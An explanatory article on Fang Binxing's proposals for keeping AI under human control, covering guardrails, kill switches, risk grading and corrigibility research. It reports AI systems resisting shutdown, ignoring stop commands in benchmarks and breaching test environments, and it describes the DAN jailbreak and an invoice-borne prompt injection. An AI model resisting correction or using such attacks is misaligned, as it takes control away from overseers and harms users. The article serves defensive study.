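# Fang Binxing's proposals for keeping AI under human control

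## Who Fang Binxing is and when he thinks AI becomes a threat

Fang Binxing is a Chinese computer scientist, best known for his part in building the Great Firewall, the system of filters that keeps internet users in China from reaching many foreign websites. In later work, he argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could become a danger to people under some conditions. His proposals for keeping it under human control include built-in fences, shutdown mechanisms, embedded ethical rules and technical testing.

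Fang was born in Harbin in 1960, took his doctorate at the Harbin Institute of Technology and became a lecturer there. He joined China's national computer emergency response centre in 1999 as deputy chief engineer and became its chief engineer and director in 2000. In that post he oversaw the development of the filtering technology, which earned him the nickname "father of the Great Firewall". He has defended the system as a "natural reaction to something newborn and unknown" and has called web censorship common around the world. According to press reports, the firewall blocked South Korean websites that he wanted to show during a talk in Harbin in April 2016, and he tried to get past it in front of the audience with a virtual private network, a tool that routes traffic around such blocks.

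Fang was president of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications until 2013. In 2019 he helped set up a school of cyber science at his old university in Harbin, whose subjects include information content security. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), a collection of public statements from both countries, lists him as director of a national engineering laboratory for network security at Guangzhou University.

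### What *anquan* means

Fang's subject in Chinese is 人工智能安全, "AI *anquan*", and *anquan* means both safety and security. Safety is freedom from accidents, such as a factory robot striking the worker beside it, while security is protection from attackers, such as an outsider who takes over the robot and makes it strike. A translator has to pick one word or write both. The English title of Fang's 2020 statement uses both: *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*. So does the English name of an industry pledge at the 2018 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, the Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development, though the headline of He (2018), *Security paramount in AI field*, mentions only security. The signatories promised privacy protection, fair algorithms and peaceful use, which is broader than what either English word usually covers.

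A set of Chinese requirements for generative AI from 2024 shows how much the word *anquan* covers. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, produced the document, which circulates in English both as "Basic Security Requirements" and as "Basic Safety Requirements". In the passages that Wasil and Durgin quote, TC260 tells companies to treat with caution any model that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, concerns that a safety researcher in California would recognise. But TC260 also counts content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system among the main risks, and it wants companies to suspend a user who enters three illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a row, or five in a day. When officials began to turn the document into a more authoritative national standard, their first draft left out the long-term risks.

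Western readers disagree about how much to read into the word *anquan*. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that Chinese policy documents have started to use it for concerns shared abroad, including existential risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." China Media Project's *how china sees ai safety* (2025) urges caution, giving as an example of "imagined convergence" a pledge on AI *anquan* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024.

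The caution applies especially to Fang because he spent most of his career working on the security of networks and of what people read on them. When he speaks or writes about AI *anquan*, he could mean hackers, forbidden content or AI that turns against its makers. The title alone does not show which, and an English reader who sees only "AI safety" may assume the last.

### The documented threshold

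At least once, Fang plainly had in mind machines that turn on people. In 2020 he published a book, *人工智能安全*, and an essay, 人工智能安全之我见 ("My view of AI *anquan*"). The reference list of *人工智能安全(精装版)*, another Chinese book on the subject, dates the essay to 15 June. His best-documented statement of when AI becomes a threat is also from 2020. Wasil and Durgin quote it from Chinese Perspectives on AI, a website of translations. Concordia AI created the site and announced it in *AI Safety in China #1*.

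The statement concerns "AI actants", where an actant is anything that acts, human or not. Fang imagines these systems evolving until they need to defend their "right to survive" and "do not hesitate to harm ..." to save themselves. They would then be autonomous systems capable of fighting people, which would be disastrous for humanity. The threat begins when machines behave as though they had a right to exist, though Fang is not granting them one here.

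This quotation is a single translated sentence, with no numbered list of conditions. Wasil and Durgin were looking specifically for statements about extreme risk, in a search they describe as neither systematic nor comprehensive. The quotation is therefore weak evidence of how much Fang worries about rogue machines compared with, say, hackers, though it is better evidence of what he thinks a rogue machine would be like.

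Fang says disaster follows once a machine needs to protect its own survival and is willing to hurt people to do so. He presents these two conditions as jointly sufficient but not as necessary, so he does not rule out a disaster that comes about some other way.

A hypothetical case helps check whether Fang's two conditions are enough. A security robot patrols a warehouse, carries a weapon and picks its own targets. Its training has left it with a strong tendency to stay switched on, and it shoots a technician who reaches for the power switch. The robot meets both conditions, and the shooting is a small-scale example of the kind of conflict Fang describes.

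If the robot had no weapon and were bolted to the floor, the technician could walk around it and pull out the plug. The robot would be just as inclined to protect itself and just as willing to do harm, so both conditions would hold without a disaster. Fang seems to assume that a system that has evolved far enough to try to defend itself will also have the power to do so. That may be a fair guess about very advanced machines, but the means to do damage are still a separate condition from the motive, and anyone who wants to prevent the disaster can work on either.

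Suppose instead that the robot still has its weapon but has no drive to survive. It would let anyone switch it off, but it misidentifies the technician as a burglar from its camera image and fires a fatal shot. A robot can therefore do serious harm without a survival motive, and a government that watched only for machines with that motive would miss this one.

The survival motive still deserves to be singled out because it makes harm hard to correct. People can stop a robot that makes a mistake and repair the fault, so that the next technician is safer, but a robot that guards its own switch resists the repair. This matters far more for a system that is powerful or widely used than for one robot in a warehouse.

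These two robots also correspond to two meanings of "loss of control" (失控) in Chinese. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, an international security institute at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in the Chinese literature, so it worked from ordinary use. The term can mean that something fails to operate according to set rules or human wishes, or that people can no longer steer and manage it. The robot with the faulty camera fits the first meaning, because it malfunctions but anybody can still turn it off. The robot that defends its switch fits the second, which is the kind of loss Fang's sentence is about.

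### Where a survival motive might come from

In Fang's account, the motive comes from evolution, which makes it sound remote, because machines would have to develop over some long period into something with a stake in its own life. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the pioneers of deep learning, described a much shorter route in testimony to the US Senate in 2023, which Wasil and Durgin also quote. He warned of an AI with a goal that "includes or implies maintenance of its own agency", and called this equivalent to a survival objective. A goal can imply this even if nobody builds in a will to live and the machine never evolves one. For example, a system with the job of running a power station for a year cannot finish the job if someone shuts it down in March, so staying on becomes part of the job. Bengio thought that this sort of loss of control could emerge within a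 few years.

If Bengio is right, Fang's first condition is easier to meet than his wording suggests, and a system nobody would describe as alive could meet it. Such a system could also become willing to harm people without anyone noticing, if its designers never gave it a reason not to.

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, however, Bengio leaves survival out and describes the danger as an AI that can act in the world by itself, in ways that could be catastrophically harmful, with no person checking whether its actions are acceptable. This description covers the robot with the faulty camera, or at least a much larger machine with the same fault. It is better for catching every dangerous system, since Fang's narrower description covers only systems that would fight back.

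The other Chinese experts in Wasil and Durgin's collection describe different ways AI could lead to disaster. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that catastrophe would be the default result of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in AI's abilities. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences suggested that a superintelligence might see people as people see ants, and asked why it should be kind to us if we are not kind to other forms of life. Unlike Zeng's superintelligence, which could harm people without feeling threatened, Fang's machines hurt people to protect themselves. This suggests they are most dangerous when someone tries to turn them off.

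### Harm without a body

A program running in a data centre can do damage through whatever connects to it. It doesn't need a weapon and a motor like the warehouse robot, which is the sort of machine the word "fight" brings to mind. With the right password, a program can move money, delete hospital records or open a valve at a chemical plant. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) recounts that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all disclosed cases in 2026 in which AI models had breached a test environment or got into outside systems.

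The means to do damage, the condition that Fang leaves unstated, should therefore depend more on access than on physical strength. A small program with an administrator's password may be more dangerous than a large robot behind a locked door. Access is also harder to inspect. An inspector can see that a robot has no weapon, but a program may pick up a new password during its work, which changes how much harm it can do without any change to the program itself.

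The lack of a body also matters for self-defence. A robot has to protect a single switch, but a program that can copy itself to another computer survives being unplugged, so it doesn't need to hurt the technician who pulls the plug. Such a program could escape human control without meeting Fang's second condition, the willingness to harm people. TC260's warning about self-replicating models comes closer to describing this danger than Fang's sentence does.

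### The worry about manipulated opinion

In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Fang raised a different concern in an interview with the Chinese outlet Red Star News, warning that people who take every answer from AI can have their views manipulated.

Fang's 2020 conditions do not cover a chatbot that slants its answers. A chatbot can do this without having any interest in its own survival, being ready to injure anyone, or being out of control. It may be doing exactly what its owner wants, in which case its users are at risk and the owner is responsible. An off switch would not help much, since the owner controls it and the users may never notice that anything is wrong.

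The warning is closer to Fang's earlier career than to his idea of machines that fight to survive. It concerns what people read and who decides it, the part of *anquan* that also includes TC260's rules on political content. Wasil and Durgin found that this concern with content set the Chinese discussion apart from the American one. The worry is reasonable in any country, since a few chatbots now answer questions for a very large number of people. But filtering the answers is unlikely to solve the problem, because whoever runs the filter also shapes what users believe. A user who relies entirely on a censored chatbot is as exposed to manipulation as one who relies on an uncensored one.

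## Safety fences, kill switches and built-in ethical rules

A safety fence limits what an AI system can do, whatever the system decides. A kill switch lets a person stop it. Built-in ethical rules shape the decisions themselves, so that the system does not choose to do harm. Ethical rules would remove one of the conditions for a threat that Fang named in 2020, a machine's willingness to hurt people. A fence would remove a condition he left unstated, the means to hurt them. A kill switch removes neither condition, but it can end an incident that has already begun, provided the machine cannot interfere with the switch.

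Fang's views on safety fences, kill switches and built-in ethical rules are not equally well documented. His sentence about "AI actants", as quoted by Wasil and Durgin, describes a danger but offers no remedy. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese paper on the kind of AI behind chatbots, gives more detailed advice. Fang is the last of its five authors, and a reader cannot tell which parts are his. The paper discusses fences at length, treats ethics mainly as a matter of fairness, and does not mention a kill switch.

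### A robot with all three safeguards

A wheeled robot that carries medicines around a hospital, for example, might have a motor controller that caps its speed at walking pace and cuts the power if the robot pushes too hard against anything. A nurse at a control desk could stop it by radio. Its planning software could also contain a rule against harming people, and reject any action that it predicts would injure someone.

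| What goes wrong | Speed and force limit | Remote stop | Rule against harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera misses a patient in the corridor | Softens the collision | Helps only if the nurse is watching | No help, because the software has registered nobody there |
| An intruder takes over the planning software | Still holds if the motor controller is separate | Works unless the intruder can block the radio | No help, because the intruder can delete it |
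| The robot delivers the wrong drug | No help | No help unless someone notices the mix-up | No help if the robot's records list the drug as correct |
| The robot tries to avoid being switched off | Limits what it can do to people in its way | Works only if the robot cannot interfere | May prevent violence, but not hiding or driving away |

If the engineers put the speed limit in the planning software, the intruder can delete it along with the ethical rule. The limit is much harder to get around if they put it in a separate controller that doesn't accept commands from the planning software.

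None of the three safeguards catches the wrong drug, which is probably the most ordinary failure in the table. A fence covers only the harms its builders foresaw, and a speed limit doesn't prevent a mix-up in the pharmacy. The hospital could add a fence for that too, such as a drawer that opens only when the barcode on the medicine matches the one on the patient's wristband.

For language models, Jia and colleagues recommend something close to the barcode check. In medicine and law, they would require systems to verify answers in real time against authoritative sources. A news or search service would show its sources and a confidence level for its answer, while a creative writing tool would not have to show either.

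### Guardrails for language models

Most of the fences in the 2026 paper are meant to stop attackers. Users can word a request so that a model ignores its restrictions, or construct an input that disrupts its processing. Jia and colleagues point out that these attacks take little skill and are easy to repeat, since anyone can copy a prompt that works. They call the defence a guardrail (护栏), and its strength depends on what the model is for.

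Under the proposals, the strictest guardrails are for models that can carry out real operations through other software. These models should have several layers of defence: software that analyses the meaning of requests, monitoring for unusual user behaviour, and tight permissions on the interfaces through which the model commands other programs. A model that only talks to the public needs a filter that can recognise hidden malicious intent. Basic rules and keyword lists are acceptable for low-risk internal use.

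Suppose a bank's assistant can make transfers, and a customer uploads an invoice in which a fraudster has hidden an instruction to send money to a stranger. The first layer may detect the instruction. If it doesn't, the second may flag that the customer has never paid this person before. If both fail, the permissions can still block the transfer, because the assistant isn't authorized to pay a new recipient until the customer confirms.

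The permissions work even if nobody recognises the attack. They are also the only layer of the three that would reliably restrain a model that caused trouble by itself, since the other two detect suspicious requests and suspicious users. For the sort of machine Fang described in 2020, tight permissions would matter far more than a better filter.

The lightest tier looks too light for some of the systems that could fall into it. An office assistant that can delete files is for internal use, but it can also carry out real operations, and Jia and colleagues do not say which of these determines its tier. It should go in the stricter one. Internal tools can also be exposed to text from outsiders. An assistant that summarises incoming email reads whatever strangers send, and a keyword list will miss a harmful instruction written in ordinary language.

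A guardrail around the conversation can also come too late, because someone who tampers with a model during training can plant harmful behaviour in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Routine checks rarely find it there. For models in critical infrastructure, the authors therefore want checks on where the model, its training data and its software components came from. For models that handle personal health records, they recommend differential privacy, a technique that adds calculated noise during training so that the model reveals very little about any one person. After release, operators of critical services would watch for odd patterns of use. Watermarks would help owners trace stolen or misused models but would not prevent misuse.

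All of this assumes that AI is fairly manageable. Jia and colleagues say that current language models run in controlled environments and behave predictably. They leave catastrophic risks to specialists, so their guardrails don't address a machine that fights for its survival. The assumption that AI is manageable already looks doubtful for models that can take actions, given the cases in 2026 in which AI systems got out of test environments or into other organisations' computers.

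### One platform for the whole industry

Jia and colleagues also want the government department in charge of the industry to lead development of a national safety platform that would provide companies with content filtering, risk detection and compliance audits. Start-ups without a security team would get decent protection, and a fix for a new attack could reach every company at once.

But if the companies relied on the platform alone, a prompt that got past it once would work against all of them. Companies with risky products would still need their own permissions and monitoring, because a national filter cannot distinguish the payments a particular bank's assistant should make from those it shouldn't.

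A central filter might make it harder for companies to manipulate people's views, the danger Fang warned of in 2023, but it would make it easier for the state to do so.

### Filtering words and limiting machines

A chatbot filter has to interpret meaning. The same question about a poison could come from a worried parent or a murderer, and a user who is refused can rephrase it and try again. Enforcing a robot's speed limit only requires comparing two numbers, so clever wording can't change the result. However, a filter can block an answer before anyone reads it, while an injury caused by a robot can't be undone.

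Physical limits are harder to build when they depend on circumstances. "Slow down near people" requires the robot to detect people, so the limit is only as reliable as the robot's camera and software. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer for robots that work around people. The layer turns written safety rules into checks that a computer can execute, and runs them on redundant hardware so that one broken part does not disable the protection. Redundancy does not help if a rule is translated incorrectly, because every copy of the hardware then runs the same mistaken check.

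### Stopping a system that is already running

To use a kill switch, somebody has to notice the problem, decide that it is serious enough and send a signal that reaches the machine. In the hospital, the nurse may be away from the desk or may hesitate because the robot is carrying urgent medicine, and the radio signal may not reach the robot in the lift.

Engineers can deal with the lost signal by letting the robot move only while it keeps receiving permission. It then stops if the radio fails or an intruder jams the signal. But it also stops whenever the network drops, perhaps in the doorway of an operating theatre. This is usually acceptable for a robot moving at walking pace, but a car on a motorway would need a way to pull over first.

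Knowing when to stop a system is the harder part. In its study of the Chinese term for loss of control, CISS explains that control requires a clear and accurate assessment of a thing and the ability to correct the process. A kill switch provides only crude correction and no assessment. CISS adds that loss of control usually appears as abnormal operation or behaviour. A nurse can see a robot swerve, but a program that copies a password during routine work may look normal to anyone who isn't reading the logs.

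In the 2026 paper, Jia and colleagues recommend an emergency response plan for medium-risk services, in case of misuse or theft of information. This is the paper's closest equivalent to a kill switch, but they do not say whether the plan should include shutting the model down, who could order a shutdown, or what would justify one.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, went further in 2023. Its statement, which Wasil and Durgin reproduce, recommends clear red lines, with "immediate termination of an AI system including all copies" if a system crosses one. Governments should cooperate to create and preserve the capacity for this. Developers of the most advanced models should also have to satisfy regulators, during training and before release, that their systems will not cross the lines. If red lines were agreed in advance, operators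 would not have to invent a standard during an emergency, though someone would still have to detect that a system had crossed one.

Shutting down "all copies" is a demanding requirement, because a company can shut down the copies on its own servers but cannot recall a model that it has published for anyone to download. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, also from 2023, calls for making AI technologies publicly available "under open-source terms". This conflicts with the shutdown requirement only when a model is dangerous enough to need a kill switch. A government would then have to choose, before the model's release, between publishing it openly and keeping the ability to shut down every copy.

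### Ethical rules and motives

Even a working kill switch does not change how a machine makes decisions. Jia and colleagues come closest to proposing built-in ethical rules when they discuss bias. For systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, they recommend correcting bias in the training data, building compulsory fairness constraints into the algorithm and auditing the results numerically. For general chatbots, they recommend teaching values through methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more answers like those rated highly.

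The first approach is easier to check than the second. A bank can compare approval rates for applicants from different groups who have similar incomes and debts. Training on feedback only gives the model a tendency, so testers have to look for situations in which the tendency fails.

A general rule against harming people is harder to write than a fairness constraint. The hospital robot may carry chemotherapy drugs, which damage healthy tissue as well as cancer, so a literal rule would stop the delivery. If the programmers add an exception for anything a doctor has prescribed, the robot will also deliver a fatal dose that a doctor prescribed by mistake. Zhang Bo, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University whom Wasil and Durgin quote, said in 2022 that people still need to clarify what it means to be "moral" and "ethical", and that the work needs specialists in law and ethics as well as engineers.

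Another group of Chinese researchers, including Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen but not Fang, wanted to shape the machine's motives as well. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider a future AI able to handle all kinds of intelligent tasks. They trace the danger to models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. They would assess a system by its capabilities, motives and behaviour.

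Their defences begin in the laboratory, where researchers should verify the theory behind the technology, make the models explainable, agree on technical standards and strictly limit the system's basic values. Once the system is in use, its operators should prevent security problems that people cause, select its motives and give it human values.

This advice is relevant to Fang's survival condition. A machine with no motive to preserve itself has no reason to resist being switched off, whereas fences and kill switches leave that motive in place and are meant to contain its consequences. But selecting motives is harder if, as Bengio argues, a survival objective can follow from some other goal. Giving a machine human values may not solve the problem either, since most people highly value their own survival. Developers would have to decide which human values to leave out, and a fence would still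 be useful in case they got it wrong.

### National rules and the choice of risk level

The Chinese government's broader plan, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, came out in September 2026, around the national cybersecurity week. *以安全治理护航人工智能产业创新* ("Safeguarding AI innovation through safety governance") (*Economic Daily*, 2026) says the framework continues an established approach of classifying risks, responding with technology and governing comprehensively.

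Jia and colleagues also classify risks before they choose safeguards, but this is poor evidence that Fang influenced the framework. They report that the United States, the European Union and China are all moving towards rules based on the level of risk, so the similarity could easily have arisen without him.

These rules give a lot of power to whoever sets the risk level. Jia and colleagues call for an AI law defining responsibilities, especially in high-risk uses, and for independent ethics and safety bodies at companies working in those areas. They do not say who would settle a dispute over whether a product is high-risk, or who could loosen its permissions once it is running. A company has a reason to choose the lowest level it can justify, because a keyword list costs much less than several layers of defence. The right level can also change after release, for instance if an assistant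 that answered staff questions is given permission to make payments.

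## Testing AI systems and grading their risks

Testing can help a regulator choose between a strict guardrail and a light one by showing how a system is likely to fail. In *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Li, Qi and Fang object to the usual kind of test, in which developers run a model once on a fixed set of questions and record the score. A medical model that passes such a test may later give outdated advice if doctors change their guidelines. Li, Qi and Fang want regular stress tests instead, with new questions based on failures found in real use.

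Fang's proposals would automate much of the testing. One program would keep searching for inputs that make the model fail, a practice known as red-teaming. The tests would adjust to the model's performance, with more questions on related abilities if it did badly on basic tasks and harder, more unusual cases if it did well. Standards would depend on the task, with strict accuracy thresholds for medical diagnosis and more tolerance for creative writing.

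In Fang Binxing's proposals, testing the model alone is not enough because the risk also depends on its users. Suppose two hospitals buy the same diagnostic software. Doctors at one check every suggestion, while doctors at the other have stopped checking because the software was usually right. The second hospital faces more risk, even though any test of the software would give the same result for both.

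For more autonomous systems, Li and colleagues want testers to look beyond a system's answers and examine whether people can control how it makes decisions and learns. This part of their advice is closest to Fang's 2020 worry about machines that fight back, but they present it as a direction for future research and do not describe a working test.

### A catalogue of past failures

The 2026 paper on language models that Fang wrote with Jia and others covers method in more detail. They wanted a way to grade risks so that regulators could match safeguards to them. Part of their funding came from a Chinese Academy of Engineering project on a national 保险箍 (literally "safety hoop") for regulating large models. The paper's English funding note appears to translate the term as "guardrails".

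They used 219 publications, more than half of them conference papers, to decide what to record about each failure. They chose five technical headings, such as training and built-in protections, and five social ones, such as regulation and how people use the model. They then filled in a standard card for each case, drawing on research papers, technical reports and a public database of AI incidents.

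One card describes how users got ChatGPT to produce material it would normally refuse by telling it to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now". According to the card, a filter can easily catch the name "DAN" but has more trouble with variations.

Six language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, drafted the cards. Software compared the drafts and, if they were similar enough, kept the one closest to the consensus. If they differed too much, three human experts reviewed the card, and two more settled any remaining dispute.

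In a trial on 100 cases, this process reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, against 0.74 for human labelling alone. Kappa measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by guessing, kappa is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. A value of 0.89 is high, but it shows only that the labels are consistent, not that they are correct. Language models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistake. If all six did, the card would go through without human review, because the experts reviewed only the disputed cards.

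The finished collection has 523 cards, covering January 2021 to December 2024. The United States accounts for 210 of them, China for 143, the European Union for 93 and the rest of the world for 77.

### Twenty-eight types of risk

Jia and colleagues sorted the cases by cause. They counted 255 under endogenous security (内生安全), which covers risks that arise inside a model without an attacker, and 268 under application security (应用安全), which covers risks that an outsider triggers on purpose. They divided all the cases into 28 types in nine categories.

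| Origin | Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous | Hallucination (false or contradictory output) | 2 | A wrong fact in medical advice |
| Endogenous | Bias and discrimination | 3 | Unfair treatment of a group in hiring |
| Endogenous | Limits and transparency | 2 | A confident answer to a question beyond the model's ability |
| Endogenous | Private and sensitive information | 3 | A leaked medical record |
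| Application | Contaminated training | 4 | A hidden trigger for harmful behaviour |
| Application | Adversarial inputs | 3 | A tiny change to an input that fools the model |
| Application | Prompt manipulation | 4 | The DAN trick |
| Application | Service abuse | 3 | A flood of requests that shuts the service down |
| Application | Information theft | 4 | Repeated queries that reconstruct training data |

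The paper describes endogenous risks as common and usually mild or moderate, and attacks as rarer but more harmful. Its almost even split between the two neither supports nor contradicts this, because it reflects what people noticed and wrote down. Thousands of small errors in private chats may go unrecorded, while one clever attack gets into a research paper.

A machine's resistance to being switched off would count as an endogenous risk, since the definition includes unintended behaviour that a model produces by itself, but it fits none of the ten endogenous types. The closest-sounding type, "capability overreach" (能力越界), means giving misleading answers to a task the model cannot handle. The method lets experts add new types, so they could fill this gap if they noticed it.

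Jia and colleagues asked three other experts to test the categories on seven real AI applications. The team reports that the categories covered more than 85% of the risks and that the experts classified more than 87% correctly. Seven applications is a small sample, and the experts used the same machine-assisted process that had produced the categories.

### From five scores to one grade

The grading method adapts DREAD, a scheme for rating risks by damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Each gets a score from 1 to 9. Reproducibility is how reliably the problem recurs, exploitability is how little skill it takes to cause it, and discoverability is how easily it comes to light. Two formulas combine the scores:

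Impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users

Likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

A grid then turns impact and likelihood into a grade.

| | Occasional (likelihood 1 to 3) | Possible (above 3, up to 7) | Frequent (above 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe impact (above 7) | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |
| Medium impact (above 3, up to 7) | Low risk | Medium risk | Medium risk |
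| Minor impact (1 to 3) | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |

Jia and colleagues illustrate the method with a search engine's chatbot that answers questions about medicines. They give it 9 for damage, because a wrong answer could kill someone, and 9 for affected users, because many people look up health questions online. Reproducibility gets 7, since the errors seemed to follow a stable pattern. Exploitability gets 8, since any patient can set off an error by asking an ordinary question. Discoverability gets 6, since spotting an error takes medical knowledge.

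Impact = 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9

Likelihood = 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2

The impact is severe and the likelihood frequent, so the grade is high. The authors call the chatbot an urgent, large-scale public safety problem.

### The medicine figures

As evidence, Jia and colleagues write that only 54% of the chatbot's 500 answers agreed with the scientific consensus. They add that experts found 42% of the answers could cause mild or moderate harm, and 22% could cause severe harm or death. These percentages appear in the original study, but they do not describe the 500 answers.

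In *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*, Andrikyan, Sametinger and colleagues asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot ten common questions about each of 50 widely prescribed drugs in April 2023. Three of the researchers picked out 20 answers because they were inaccurate, incomplete or possibly dangerous. Seven medication safety experts rated only those 20, and all three percentages come from their ratings.

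The full set of 500 answers looks much better, with a median accuracy of 100% and an average of about 89%. Of the 484 answers that the researchers could check, 126 conflicted with the reference information in some way and 16 conflicted with it completely. Raters judged 22% of the 20 answers they reviewed for harm to be dangerous, which is about four answers, or just under 1% of the 500. The true share could be higher, because nobody rated the other 480 for harm.

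The same mistake appears in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 838*, which applies the percentages to the chatbot's answers in general and does not mention the subset of 20. Jia and colleagues drew cases from this database, though they cite the original study for the medicine example. BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, had explained in its October 2024 announcement that the experts rated only a selected subset. Anyone who builds a risk catalogue from incident records needs to check the original studies, because errors in the records can affect the risk grades.

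In this case, correcting the figures would probably not change the grade. The damage score can stay at 9, since a single wrong answer could still be fatal. The reproducibility score should fall because the errors look less regular than the authors supposed, but even at the minimum of 1, the likelihood would be 4.8. This would change the likelihood rating from "frequent" to "possible", and both lead to a high grade when the impact is severe. The method therefore gives the same result whether a fifth of the answers are dangerous or only a hundredth. A regulator can use it to identify a danger that deserves attention, but not to learn much about how common that danger is.

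### What the weights do

A panel of experts set the weights by comparing the factors in pairs. They judged damage to be 1.5 times as important as affected users, which gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. They considered reproducibility and exploitability equally important, and each twice as important as discoverability. The authors report that these judgements passed a check for contradictions. Passing does not show that 1.5 was the right ratio, and the check could not have failed for impact, because impact has only two factors and a single comparison cannot contradict itself.

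The medicine example does not test the impact weights either, since two scores of 9 give 9 under any weights. The weights matter more when a danger is serious but affects few people. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose to patients with a very rare disease, an assessor might score damage at 9 and affected users at 2. The impact is then 6.2, which is only medium, so the risk cannot be high however often the chatbot makes the error. But Jia and colleagues say elsewhere that false answers that endanger life are high-risk. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would raise the impact to 7.6 and remove the conflict.

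Under the discoverability criterion, a weakness that is easy to find gets a higher score. This makes sense for attacks, because criminals can't use a weakness they don't know about. It makes less sense when the fault lies in the model itself, because the people who most need to find it are the ones who would repair it.

A hypothetical hospital AI system that occasionally ignores a command to stop could score 9 for potential damage and 8 for affected users, giving an impact of 8.6. If the fault is hard to reproduce (3), hard to trigger deliberately (3) and almost invisible (1 for discoverability), the likelihood is 2.6 and the grade is medium. If a specialist audit could find the fault, discoverability might rise to 6 and the likelihood to 3.6, which makes the grade high. The authors treat concealment as making a risk worse when they discuss false answers and contaminated training, but their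 formula gives the better hidden fault a lower grade.

### Risks without a precedent

The scale stops at 9, which represents the worst outcome that Jia and colleagues consider predictable and manageable. They leave catastrophic risks to specialists because these are extremely unlikely, have complicated causes and involve deep uncertainty. This is reasonable mathematically, since nobody can say how reliably a disaster recurs if it has never happened. But they do not say what would prompt a regulator to call in the specialists, and a catalogue of past failures is unlikely to show when they are needed.

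The three grades also depend on the paper's assumption that today's models are predictable in controlled environments. Its introduction, however, lists the unexpected emergence of new risks among the features of language models. Newer evidence also counts against the assumption. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute of 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents during controlled cyber tests. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the tests caused no known harm.

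Testing can also reveal dangerous behaviour before it causes an incident. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assessed 22 Chinese and American models against a list of 94 risks, ranging from privacy violations to self-replication and loss of control. Yi Zeng, who compared people facing a superintelligence to ants, co-wrote the paper.

In one test, Tong and colleagues gave models long tasks with a strong incentive to finish, and checked whether the models obeyed a human command to stop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 2% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 33%. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 built for long reasoning failed every time. The researchers call this "goal fixation". A model can ignore an interruption simply because it is still following its earlier instructions, so the results do not show that the models wanted to survive.

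Two models have failure rates of 0.11 and 0.09 in a column of percentages, which look like fractions that should read 11% and 9%. A separate test is meant to measure how well people can supervise a model, but it consists of very difficult questions, so a high failure rate may show little more than that the model got them wrong.

The benchmark also supports Li and colleagues' case for stress tests. Llama 4 Maverick complied about 1% of the time when testers asked directly for harmful content, but about 30% of the time when they used jailbreaks, which are tricks like DAN that get around a model's restrictions. A developer who ran only the direct test would have thought the model much safer than it was.

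Results like these could also make the DREAD scores more accurate. If the hospital's system ignored every stop command in a test before release, an assessor could raise reproducibility from 3 to 9. Even with discoverability still at 1, this would raise the likelihood from 2.6 to 5 and the grade from medium to high.

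## How the proposals compare with alignment research on shutdown

Fences and kill switches act on an AI system from outside. Researchers who work on alignment, which means making AI pursue what people intend, also study the system's goals. They ask whether a machine would resist being stopped, and how to build one that has no reason to. For the hospital robot, a fence builder checks that the stop signal arrives and cuts the motor, while an alignment researcher asks whether the planning software would treat the nurse at the control desk as an obstacle to delivering the medicine.

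Fang warned in 2020 about machines that defend themselves, and alignment researchers who study shutdown share this worry. But the papers he has co-written mostly propose limits imposed from outside the AI.

### Why a machine might resist its off switch

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. It would not deceive or manipulate them to avoid correction or shutdown. It would repair a broken safety device, or at least report the fault, and any new AI it built would be corrigible too.

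They argue that most machines built to maximise a score would fail this test by default, because staying on helps with almost any goal. Bengio later gave the same reason.

The obvious remedy is to give the machine points for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the number of points is hard to get right. Suppose the machine expects 10 points from finishing its work. If shutting down earns only 3, the machine gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down earns 15, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. At 10, it has no reason to do either. But the engineers would have to keep the two amounts equal as the machine's prospects changed, and a machine indifferent to the button has no reason to repair it. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

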